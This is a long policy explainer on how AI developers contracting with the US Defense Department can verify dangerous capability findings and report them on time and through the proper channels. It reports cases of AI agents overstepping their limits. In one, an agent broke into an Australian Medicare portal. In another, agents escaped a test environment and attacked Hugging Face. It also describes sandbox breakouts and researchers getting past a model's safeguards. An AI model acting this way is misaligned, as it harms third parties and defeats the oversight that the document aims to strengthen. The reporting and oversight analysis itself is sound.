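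A handful of repeats may not be enough. If the model really succeeds 5% of the time, another 20 runs have a 36% chance of producing no successes, so the company could dismiss a real capability. It would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. AISI's experience with Zero Energy gives an idea of how long this would take. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security. At 15.4 hours per run, a company with one practice network could complete only ten runs in seven days. With ten copies of the network, it could complete 59 runs in under four days, for about $10,000 in tokens. The company should therefore prepare the copies before it has a finding.

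A company also needs a safe place to repeat dangerous tests. AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests in August after agents with internet access acted against real people outside their task. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most of the testing could resume, after the institute had tightened internet access and begun monitoring runs in real time. A company in the same position could not repeat a dangerous test before a seven-day deadline. It should report the single result and explain why it has not repeated the test.

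People should design the follow-up tests, even when time is short. METR's researchers asked models to design evaluations during the work for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models can help search long logs, as METR found with GPT-5.

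**An independent reviewer should check the finding on days 3 to 6.** The reviewer should be someone who did not build the test and whose bonus does not depend on the model's release. If the test used classified material, the reviewer must have a clearance and a need to know, so the company should choose two or three people in advance. The company should give the reviewer the full logs before sharing the team's conclusion, and ask them to look for the most likely innocent explanation. The review can overlap with the repeats, because much of it is reading the logs of the original run.

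An outside organization will be more independent than a colleague, but only if the company lets it speak freely. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. For a later study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the study's findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

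That arrangement is a reasonable minimum for a public document. DoD should get more, because it can protect confidential evidence and may have to act on it. The company should agree beforehand that a cleared reviewer who disagrees with the test team may send DoD a dissenting opinion, with the evidence.

**On day 7**, the company should report how confident it is in each claim it can support. It might be 95% confident that the file was copied, 70% confident that the model did so without a leaked password, and unable to give a success rate narrower than 1% to 20%. These numbers are more useful than a word such as "preliminary" because an official can see which part of the finding is in doubt. The company should also state the test conditions, including whether anyone was defending the network. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre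 cautioned that the results did not show that a model could evade a capable one.

If the company finds an innocent explanation that fully accounts for the finding before the deadline, it may have nothing to report. It should still keep a dated note of the explanation and the evidence, since the same behaviour could appear again on a network without the fault. If the explanation is only plausible, the finding is still open and the company should report it.

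### Verifying first or reporting first

Surprising results are often wrong, and scientists have other good reasons to finish checking before they tell anyone. Many people who hear a striking claim never hear the correction, and the qualifications tend to disappear as others repeat it, as happened with Astra's 99.9%. A team that has announced a capability may also find it harder to admit that the test was faulty. A short deadline can also draw staff away from a careful investigation that would have settled the question.

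An initial report marked as unverified records what a test produced and which checks remain, without claiming that the capability is real. It will still be accurate if the result turns out to be an error. Government evaluators already publish this way. AISI and CAISI, its American counterpart, released findings on a Chinese model in July, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) has the word "Preliminary" in its title and shows 95% intervals around the scores.

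This answers the objection about accuracy better than the objection that caveats will be dropped. An official who briefs a general may leave out the word "unverified", however prominent it was in the report. But a confidential report has far fewer readers than a news story, and the company knows who they are and can send them corrections. The concern about distracting staff is a reason to make the initial report short rather than late.

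It is better to do the day 1 check before telling DoD, and to report before the rest of the work is finished if the deadline requires it. Reading one log takes a day and will catch many of the most embarrassing errors. The later work takes longer, and DoD can use that time to prepare.

OpenAI publicly followed roughly this course with Astra. On Friday 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyber capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the evidence came from expert assessments and from internal tests over the previous few days. The company had reached its conclusion only the night before the announcement. It immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and promised further tests with government agencies and outside organizations.

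By 1 September OpenAI had checked the benchmark score against newer flaws and had experts test Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. Astra broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer, and it gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI then concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold. It released Astra with additional safeguards two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, everyone outside the company would have learned that Astra might meet the threshold 25 days later than they did.

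The sequence shows that a developer can make an accurate public statement within a day of its first internal conclusion, and can act on a suspected capability before proving it. OpenAI's monitoring rules, as it described them in August, also require action before proof. Staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. This is sensible when a pause does little harm compared with a break-in.

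One correct early warning does not show how often such warnings will be correct. OpenAI also had something to gain, because announcing that a model may be dangerously capable also advertises it. A company reporting privately to DoD would have less of that incentive and might worry more about losing a contract.

"Cannot rule out" is also a weak phrase by itself. No company can completely rule out that a model has some undiscovered skill, so the phrase could apply to every model. It was informative in August because OpenAI had tested earlier models, including Sol, against the same threshold and had placed them at High instead. A company using the phrase in a report to DoD should also state for which earlier models it could rule out the capability, and which new result prevents it from doing so now.

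## Writing the report and sending it through the right channel

After a week of checks, the researcher's company has to describe its result so that an official can understand it in a few minutes. It also has to send the report to someone whose receipt of it counts as notice, through a system approved to carry the information.

### What an initial report contains

The fullest public list of what a report should contain is in section 5(d) of S. 4656, a U.S. Senate bill. A contractor would describe the incident, give the dates when it occurred and when the company discovered it, and identify the model, system or test environment. It would also assess the possible effect on DoD's missions and decisions, list the steps it had taken to contain or investigate the matter, and state whether it had told any other federal agency. These details would be required only "to the extent known at the time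 of submission", so missing details would not excuse a late report.

Under two other items on the list, the company would explain how someone compromised or misused the model, and whether anyone had accessed or altered its weights, source code, training data or safety systems. For a finding without an incident, the answer will usually be "none known". The company should write that out, because an official cannot tell whether a blank means "none known" or that the company forgot to answer.

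The bill's list leaves out much of what an official needs to judge a test result. A capability report should also cover:

- the test conditions, including the tools the model had, which safeguards were off, and whether anyone was defending the target
- the number of runs and successes, for the new model and for the version DoD uses
- the company's confidence in each claim
- the evidence that would overturn the result

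The last item is the least familiar, but it helps an official decide whether to act now or wait a week for the remaining checks.

In the sample below, the researcher found her result on 2 March, and the model succeeded once more on a rebuilt network three days later. M5 is the new model and M4 is the version DoD uses.

> **Initial report, unverified, 9 March.** On 2 March our unreleased model M5 attacked a practice office network on a researcher's instructions. In 1 of 20 runs it reached the last server and copied the marked file. We discovered this the same day. On 5 March it succeeded in 1 of 20 runs on a rebuilt network with new passwords. M4 never passed the second machine. Nobody was defending either network. We are 95% confident that M5 copied the file and 70% confident that no leaked password helped it. Finding such a password would overturn the result. DoD does not have M5, so we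 know of no present effect on its missions. We have restricted access to M5 and kept all logs. We have told no other federal agency.

The report describes what the model did but not how, so it would be of little use to an attacker who obtained it. It also leaves out the company's legal analysis. S. 4656 would not waive legal privilege, and the lawyers' opinion on whether the finding is material belongs in a separate document.

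Suppose the separate team finishes on day 12 and finds an innocent explanation for the original success but not for the later one.

> **Supplemental report, 14 March.** This corrects our report of 9 March. We withdraw the success of 2 March. M5 found a password in a backup file that we had taken for part of the network, but a colleague had left the file there by mistake. All 20 runs that day could reach the file, so we no longer count them. We still count the success of 5 March. A separate team found no leaked password or scoring fault behind it, and we are now 90% confident that M5 worked out that attack. The observed success rate is 1 in 20, with a 95% interval from 0.1% to 25%. Please correct any briefing that mentions two successes. We will report on 59 further runs by 23 March.

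The correction names the claim the company is withdrawing, because an official who has already briefed a superior needs to know which statement to retract. A vaguer notice such as "we have revised our assessment" might lead DoD to dismiss the whole finding or to go on believing all of it.

Under S. 4656, contractors would send initial reports to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering but supplemental updates, including corrections, to "the Secretary". Unless DoD's guidance named a single address, a company should send each update to both offices and quote the date and reference number of the original report.

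### Choosing the channel

A company under contract to DoD has four obvious places to send a finding today.

| Channel | What it is for | Risk of sending a capability finding only there |
|---|---|---|
| Contracting officer, or agreements officer under an OTA | Notices and deliverables that the contract requires | The officer may not see why the finding matters |
| FSO | Clearance matters, and anything that may be classified | The report may go to DCSA while the contract deadline keeps running |
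| DIBNet, the cyber incident portal | Cyber incidents under the DFARS clause | Staff may treat it as a break-in, and the details spread by unclassified email |
| Programme office, which uses the model | Technical warnings and questions | The message may not count as notice under the contract |

The company should send formal notice to the recipient named in the contract and copy the programme office, which can usually act fastest because its engineers know the model and can postpone an update or remove a tool. Suppose the contract requires notice to the contracting officer within seven days, but the researcher emails only a programme engineer on day 5. The engineer is on leave and forwards the message to the contracting officer on day 9. The company has missed its deadline by two days, although it told DoD in time.

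A report filed through the portal can spread further than the contractor realises. Under the procedures in the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40*, which took effect in February 2026, the DoD Cyber Crime Center sends the report by unclassified encrypted email to every contracting officer named on the form, and those officers notify the offices that use the contracts. If a company with four DoD contracts lists them all, a description of its model's attack technique could reach eight inboxes. That is reasonable for a break-in that may affect all four contracts, but it is a poor way to circulate a laboratory finding, and a serious mistake if any of the details turn out to be classified.

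When a finding might be classified, the company should start with the FSO, who knows which networks, couriers and safes the government has approved. The clearance rules in the eCFR require companies to mark reports that contain classified information and to label any information they submit in confidence. If classified information has leaked at a government site where a company's engineers work, the company must report to the head of the facility as well as to DCSA.

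If a subcontractor reports to DCSA that its prime contractor may be unable to protect classified information, it must also tell the prime contractor that it has made a report. A developer that doubts whether its cloud host can contain a model should therefore expect the host to learn of the report, and should decide beforehand who will notify the host.

### Who decides whether a finding is classified

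A company cannot classify its own discovery. Under Executive Order 13526, which has governed classification since 2009, only officials with original classification authority can classify new information. The government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. The official must also be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do.

In classified work, an official has often already decided how sensitive information must be classified. The contract's security specification, DD Form 254, refers staff to a classification guide. If the guide lists "weaknesses in network X" as Secret, then a test log showing how a model entered a replica of network X is also Secret, and staff mark it that way without asking anyone.

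The guide may not cover the finding, since it was probably written without unexpected model behaviour in mind. In that case, the order requires a contractor who believes the information needs classification to protect it as if it were classified and send it promptly to the agency responsible for the subject. The agency has 30 days to decide, so a company with a seven-day reporting deadline cannot wait for the answer. It should assume the highest classification level that seems plausible and send the report by a method approved for that level.

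The researcher's result is probably unclassified. Her company paid for the test, used a commercial model and attacked an invented network, so the government does not own or control the information. DoD could still classify its own conclusions after reading the report, for example that the same attack would work on a particular headquarters. The company's logs would remain unclassified, but the company would have to keep them separate from the classified conclusion that made them important.

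Much of what DoD contractors handle is controlled unclassified information (CUI). CUI is information that the government creates or holds, or that a company creates or holds for it, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect. Covered defense information, the term used in the DFARS cyber clause, is largely CUI. A report that a company writes as a contract deliverable may be CUI from the first draft. The company's notes on a purely commercial test are not CUI, although DoD may treat any copy it receives as CUI.

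If the report is CUI, the company has to write and store it on a system that meets NIST SP 800-171, the required security standard. In July, the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) suspended the next phase of the department's cybersecurity certification scheme for contractors but kept that standard. An AI company's everyday chat and document tools may not meet the standard. Staff should also not ask a commercial chatbot to edit the report, even if their own company makes it.

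### When the discoverer has no clearance

An uncleared engineer can discover something that an official later classifies, and she has done nothing wrong by knowing it. The problem arises if she then shows the log to colleagues, as she will naturally want to.

She should stop circulating it and approach the FSO without giving details, as a cleared colleague would. The FSO can then find a cleared colleague with a need to know, who takes over the log and writes the classified part of the report. The engineer can describe what she saw to that colleague, but she may not be able to read the finished report or hear DoD's assessment of it. That makes the finding harder to verify, since she knows the test better than anyone. The company can reduce this problem by getting her full account before the cleared colleague adds anything from classified sources.

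A company with no facility clearance has no facility security officer (FSO) and nowhere to keep classified material. It should call the contracting officer, say only that it may have sensitive information to report, and ask how to deliver it.

### Nuclear weapons information

Information about nuclear weapons falls under a different law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and on the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has removed it from the category. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because no official has to classify it first. If a model under test produces a workable detail of a weapon design that is not already public, the output may be Restricted Data as soon as it appears.

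Courts have not settled whether the law can bind people who worked out the information privately. In 1979 the government won a temporary order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had assembled largely from unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so no higher court decided the question. An AI company would be unwise to test the law again, since the penalties include long prison terms.

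Staff who see such output should stop the test, isolate the machine and call the FSO, who can bring in the Department of Energy, which is in charge of Restricted Data. They should not run the prompt again to check that the answer is consistent, although that would be the right step for almost any other finding. It is better to arrange this kind of testing with the department in advance, as Anthropic has done with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that maintains nuclear weapons.

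### Limits on telling others

Once DoD has the report, the company may want to have an outside laboratory repeat the test or to publish the result. DFARS's *Disclosure of Information* (2016), clause 252.204-7000, can prevent both. It forbids a contractor from releasing unclassified information "pertaining to any part of this contract or any program related to this contract" to anyone outside its organization, unless the information is already public, the contracting officer has approved in writing, or the work counts as fundamental research.

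Contracting officers include the clause when a contractor will handle or produce unclassified information that may be unsuitable for public release. Negotiators can also add it to other transaction agreements (OTAs). Textron Systems' *Tailored FAR and DFARS Clauses Incorporated Into Agreement* has a version that refers to an agreement officer instead of the contracting officer but otherwise follows the standard wording closely.

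A request for approval must identify the information, the medium and the purpose, and the contractor must submit it at least ten business days before the planned release. The Department of Defense estimated in 2020 that each request takes about three hours to prepare, with roughly 3,000 submitted a year. The obstacle is the wait, because ten business days is at least two calendar weeks. A company that asks on the day of the finding therefore cannot send its logs to an outside evaluator before a seven-day deadline. The clause also sets no deadline for the officer's answer.

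The company could ask for approval when it signs the contract, naming the evaluator and describing the kind of logs it would share. An officer may refuse, because the clause requires "specific information" and nobody can specify a finding that does not yet exist. It is more reliable to have the evaluator repeat the test on the commercial version of the model, using a practice network unrelated to the contract. If the replication succeeds, the company can probably publish it. If it fails, the difference may come from something in the DoD version, and the company cannot explain this publicly without approval.

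The exemption for fundamental research covers basic and applied research whose results scientists would ordinarily publish. The project must involve no covered defense information, and the contracting officer must determine in writing that it is fundamental research. Under DoD's procedures, the officer decides this when the project is added to the statement of work. A company that finds something interesting partway through a project therefore cannot then claim the exemption unless the two sides modify the contract. A university group testing models for DoD should obtain the determination before it begins, or its students may be unable to publish their theses.

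Patent law can impose secrecy even on privately funded work. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defence agencies can review patent applications, and if an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the Patent Office orders the applicant to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely, and breaking one is a crime. If a company applied to patent the training method behind a new AI capability, an order could cover the method, though not the mere finding that the capability exists. The company would then need permission to describe the method to an outside evaluator, who might be unable to repeat the result without it. A company that wants replication should weigh that risk against the value of a patent before filing.

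These limits are tightest for the findings that most need independent checking. A company can publish a modest cyber score for a commercial model without asking anyone, while a startling result from a military version may reach only a few cleared reviewers. DoD could compensate by paying to replicate such results itself, which would not require releasing them outside the government.

### State and European duties

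A developer may also have to report the same event to authorities outside defence. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that amendments signed in March brought it close to the Californian law. Both laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and reserve some duties for the largest companies. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places general-purpose models on the European market, wherever the company is based, and its duty to report incidents covers models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones.

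| Rule | What the developer reports | Deadline and recipient | Does it cover the researcher's result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, critical safety incidents | Stolen weights or loss of control leading to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception by a model | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if death or serious injury is imminent | No |
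| SB 53, internal use | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, to the same office | Possibly, if the assessment relies on it |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
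| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, such as deaths or disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay", to the EU's AI Office; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code of practice | No, though the code's separate model report may have to include it |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the governor's memo, which counts New York's 72 hours from when the company determines that an incident has occurred, the latest of the possible triggers. But the memo came three months before the final amendments, so a company should take the trigger from the enacted text. California's period runs from discovery under the final law, although a California Assembly analysis of the bill describes it as 15 days from the incident itself.

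California's duty on internal use comes closest to covering a capability finding. It requires large developers to confidentially send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the bill text published by the law firm Sidley. If the researcher's company let M5 work unattended on its own servers and assessed whether the model could break out and do catastrophic harm, her result would clearly belong in that assessment. The state might then receive a summary of it even if no federal rule required a report. The threshold is high, however. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* summarizes a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

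California can share the incident reports it receives, so DoD could learn of an incident from the state. According to CalMatters (2025), the public cannot obtain these reports through records requests, but the state will share them with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed. The statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, also allows the state to pass reports to the federal government after strongly considering the risks to national security and trade secrets. Under S. 4656, a company need only name the federal agencies it has told, but it should also mention state and European reports.

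The disclosure clause's ten business days are hard to fit within these deadlines. In California, a company that makes its request on the day of discovery has about one day to spare, or none if a public holiday falls in that period. New York's 72-hour deadline passes well before the ten business days are up. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract, but a company can usually avoid the conflict by describing only the model and the harm, and leaving out the contract, the customer and any military task. A company cannot send classified information to a state office that lacks the authority to receive it, whatever the deadline.

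Both states may eventually accept a federal report in place of their own. Davis Polk notes that the New York office can approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting, and California has a similar power. S. 4656 might qualify for some incidents if Congress passed it. Until a state accepts a federal standard, a company should file separately with that state.

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems that companies supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A version that only DoD uses would very probably fall outside the Act. A general model that the company sells to both European businesses and DoD remains covered, because its use is not exclusively military. The exclusion also refers to "systems", whereas the incident duty concerns general-purpose models, so a defence contract may not remove the underlying model from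 the Act. If the company's report to the AI Office would include controlled technical information, it must also check American export rules before sending the report abroad.

Suppose an agent under test escapes, disables a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The European code would give its signatories two days to report the disruption of critical infrastructure, if it was serious and irreversible, and ten days to report the death. New York would allow 72 hours, and California 15 days, or 24 hours if more lives were in immediate danger. S. 4656 would allow seven days for unauthorized autonomous action. The company should agree on one short factual account within the first day and use it in every report, adding only what each recipient needs. If a different team writes each account, the authorities may compare them and find different dates of discovery.

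## How reporting fails, and what the duties do to incentives

A reporting duty can fail at any point between a model's action and an official's response. Staff may miss what happened, keep it to themselves, wait too long, or send so many reports that nobody reads them. An official who receives a clear report on time may still do nothing. Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 show how long some of these failures last.

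### The Medicare break-in

On 18 June US time (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent researching Australian medical spending failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

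OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after searching billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, Australian time, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The government therefore learned of the break-in 83 days after it happened, by Australian dates. OpenAI apparently didn't know about it for the first 54 days, but knew for the remaining 29 without telling the government.

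Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was "deeply disappointed" by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him saying the company had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information".

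No published duty clearly required OpenAI to report sooner. Australia is still considering whether to require reports of AI-related cyber incidents. The American DFARS clause covers a contractor's own systems, the clearance rules concern classified information and cleared people, and California's law mostly covers incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic harm. The redacted parts of OpenAI's DoD agreement could contain a stricter duty.

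Under S. 4656, OpenAI would probably have had seven days to report unauthorized autonomous action to DoD, but the bill would not have required anyone to tell Australia. A duty to notify the victim would have been more useful here, because only Services Australia could repair the portal.

### The Hugging Face break-in

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and research tools. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and disclosed it the next day. By then Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and begun containing it without knowing who was responsible, according to *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), an article by the government contracts team at the law firm Spencer Fane.

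The DFARS clause probably did not apply to this attack either, because the target was another company. California's item on deception by a model might have applied, since the agents had escaped their test environment. If it did, OpenAI had until 4 August, 15 days after discovery, to report the attack.

S. 4656 might have allowed only 72 hours to report, because item A covers a model's attempt to break into systems that hold model weights, and Hugging Face stores a great many. But many of those weights are public, so a company could argue that item A was not meant to cover them.

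The table counts both deadlines from the date when OpenAI is known to have identified its own agents.

| | Medicare | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 18 June | 11 to 13 July |
| OpenAI identifies its agents | By 12 August | 20 July |
| Due under a 72-hour rule | 15 August | 23 July |
| Due under a seven-day rule | 19 August | 27 July |
| OpenAI's first known notice | 10 September, to Services Australia | 21 July, in public |

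In the Medicare case, a 72-hour rule would have brought the notice forward by 26 days and a seven-day rule by 22, but the government would still have learned of the break-in about two months after it happened. In the Hugging Face case, neither rule would have made OpenAI disclose the attack sooner, although a rule might have required a separate notice to DoD.

### Findings that nobody notices or passes on

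In both cases, most of the delay came before the company knew what its agents had done. A deadline that starts at discovery cannot shorten that part of the delay, but a duty to monitor could. If a rule had required OpenAI to review its riskiest cyber tests within 24 hours, staff would have looked at the first runs against Hugging Face by 12 July, while the attack was still going on.

Monitoring is harder on DoD's networks. In its lawsuit against the department, Anthropic established that it cannot see the prompts DoD gives its models. The government version of Claude records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). DoD staff would have to notice problems themselves, and some may not be monitoring for them. The Government Accountability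 Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials, each working on a military AI project. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

A researcher might also not report a finding because she assumes it was a fault in the test, or her manager might want to wait until after a product launch. The public record doesn't show whether anything like this happened at OpenAI between August and September, but Kwon's explanation suggests that the company knew and chose to wait.

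A company can make it harder for findings to go unreported by sending any result in a listed domain that is still unexplained after three days to someone outside the product team, whether or not the researcher's manager agrees. That person should sign and date any decision not to report. The record would protect a manager who made an honest mistake and make it difficult for a dishonest one to claim later that nobody had raised the matter.

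### Reporting everything

A company that fears punishment for failing to report something may report every oddity. Banks have done this under American rules on suspicious transactions. Financial firms file more than four million reports a year under these rules, partly because a regulator can punish a bank for a missing report but seldom for an unnecessary one.

AI developers could produce a similar flood of reports. According to Information Age, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents and is spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for more. If OpenAI sent DoD a separate report on every anomaly it found, officials could easily miss a serious one. DoD could instead ask for individual reports of serious findings and a monthly summary of the rest. The summary would also show patterns, such as twenty minor attempts to get around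 the same control.

### What DoD can do to a company that fails to report

Enforcement depends on which duty the company broke. Under an ordinary procurement contract, a contracting officer would usually first give the company written notice and at least ten days to correct the failure. If it did not, the government could terminate the contract for default and charge the company any extra cost of buying the work elsewhere. Under an OTA, the agreement determines when DoD may terminate and what happens next.

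A company that disagrees about whether a finding is reportable generally cannot stop work during the dispute. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that the standard disputes clause requires a contractor to keep performing and to comply with the contracting officer's decisions during an appeal. A contractor with a bad performance record can also lose future work, because officials rate contractors at least once a year and use the ratings to choose among bidders.

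DoD may be reluctant to terminate a contract with one of the few companies that can supply a frontier model. It cancelled a stealth aircraft contract with General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas in 1991, but Trope notes that it usually keeps considering bids from companies in that position.

Withholding payment is a milder option. When required technical data is late or deficient, DoD's standard clause lets a contracting officer withhold 10% of the contract price, or less if the contract specifies a lower amount. If a $20 million contract contained that clause and required a test report as technical data, leaving out the report could delay $2 million in payment. Under an OTA with milestones, DoD could refuse to accept an incomplete milestone and withhold its payment. Neither method works for a finding outside the deliverables.

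For serious misconduct, the government can suspend a company from new federal contracts during an investigation, or debar it, usually for up to three years. Grounds for debarment include fraud and wilful failure to perform. A company normally receives notice and a chance to respond before debarment, but a suspension can start immediately. One late report would rarely justify either measure.

**False certifications are more dangerous for a company than late reports.** Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim of between about $14,000 and $29,000 (in 2025). A claim can be false because the company certified that it met a requirement when it had not. The act covers requests for federal money generally, so companies with other transaction agreements (OTAs) are not exempt.

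S. 5601 would require a company to certify every 90 days that it has reported all known material incidents. A company that certifies this after its test team has found an unreported incident could be liable for later invoices if it knew the certification was false and the falsehood mattered to DoD's decision to pay. Knowledge here includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, so an executive could not safely sign after telling the test team to keep its results to itself. But the Supreme Court said in 2016 that if the government keeps paying after it learns of a breach, that is strong evidence that the breach did not matter to payment.

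One case shows how this can work with technical results. MORSECORP, a defence contractor, told DoD in 2021 that it had scored 104 on a cybersecurity assessment. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that the real score was -142, but the company did not correct the record until June 2023. It paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle allegations under the False Claims Act. DoD had asked for that score, but no comparable duty yet requires a company to certify what its models can do.

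### When an employee reports over the company's objection

Suppose the researcher's managers decide not to tell DoD about her result and order her to drop it. If she reports it anyway, 10 U.S.C. 4701 may protect her. This statute forbids defence contractors and subcontractors to dismiss, demote or otherwise punish employees for certain disclosures. She must reasonably believe that her information is evidence of one of these:

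- gross mismanagement or waste, or abuse of authority, connected with a DoD contract or grant
- a violation of a law, rule or regulation related to such a contract or grant
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety

One success in twenty on a practice network would be hard to fit into any of them. Her position would be much stronger if her company had left the result out of a test report that the contract required, or had signed a false certification. It would also be stronger if Congress passed S. 4656, because concealing a reportable finding could then violate a legal requirement related to the contract.

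She must also choose the right recipient. The statute covers disclosures to members and committees of Congress, inspectors general, GAO, law enforcement, courts, and the DoD employees who oversee the contract. It also covers disclosures to managers at her own company whose job is to investigate misconduct, but not disclosures to journalists.

If the company punishes her, she has three years to complain to DoD's inspector general. DoD can order the company to reinstate her with back pay, and she can sue if the department refuses or takes too long. She cannot sign these rights away in an employment contract. But the statute refers to contracts and grants, and a company might argue that an OTA is neither. An employee working under an OTA should get legal advice before relying on the statute.

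Section 4701 has wide exceptions for intelligence work. It does not apply to intelligence agencies, and it does not protect an agency contractor's employee if the disclosure concerns the agency's activities or if the employee discovered the information while working for the agency. The NSA is part of DoD but is also an intelligence agency, so the section would not protect an engineer who saw a model misbehave on an NSA contract. A separate law, 50 U.S.C. 3234, protects intelligence contractors' employees who report to bodies such as an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee. It leaves enforcement to the president and does not give employees the same right to sue.

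Neither law lets an employee send classified information to someone who isn't authorized to receive it. The usual routes are a cleared company official, DoD's inspector general through its classified hotline, or a congressional committee through staff cleared for the subject. At the NSA and DoD's other intelligence agencies, a contractor's employee can take an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If the inspector general decides that it does, the head of the agency has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. If the employee doesn't get a satisfactory result, they can go to those committees directly, after notifying the inspector general and following instructions on handling the material.

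Commercial staff without clearances may have another option in California. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks when they tell state or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The researcher probably has such a job, but her result probably doesn't meet the law's standard for danger.

### Why a duty to report can discourage testing

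If a duty to report starts only when a company discovers something, the company can avoid it by not looking. Suppose a test costs $100,000 and has a one-in-five chance of producing a reportable result. Each report delays a product, which costs the company $5 million. The expected cost of running the test is $1.1 million, and $1 million of that comes from the duty.

The Medicare case shows this worry is realistic. OpenAI found the break-in by searching its old logs. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company had not emailed Services Australia. The government was right to object to the 29-day delay, but a developer that had never searched would have had nothing to report and escaped the criticism.

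Companies have other reasons to look. They need tests to decide which safeguards a model requires, and a customer or rival may discover the capability anyway. Looking also lets them give assurances, as when Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had searched for unauthorized activity on Australian government systems and found none. These reasons are strongest for famous companies and conspicuous failures, and weaker for a test of an obscure skill in an unreleased model.

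A company may also fear that DoD will use a report against it. Besides delaying one version, an official might cite an alarming result when refusing to renew a contract or publicly accusing the company of building an unsafe product. Two disputes between Anthropic and the government help show how justified that fear is.

### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before sharing Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 with any foreign national, including its own employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not check every user's nationality in that time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

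Amazon researchers had prompted the order by getting past Fable 5's safeguards and using it to find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic's tests showed that less capable models could do the same, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. The Commerce Secretary withdrew the controls almost 20 days later. In return, Anthropic agreed to give the government access to new frontier models before release, share information about ways around its safeguards, and report malicious activity.

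According to Spencer Fane's article on these events, the department kept the right to reimpose the controls but did not define when it would do so. The commitments also bind only Anthropic.

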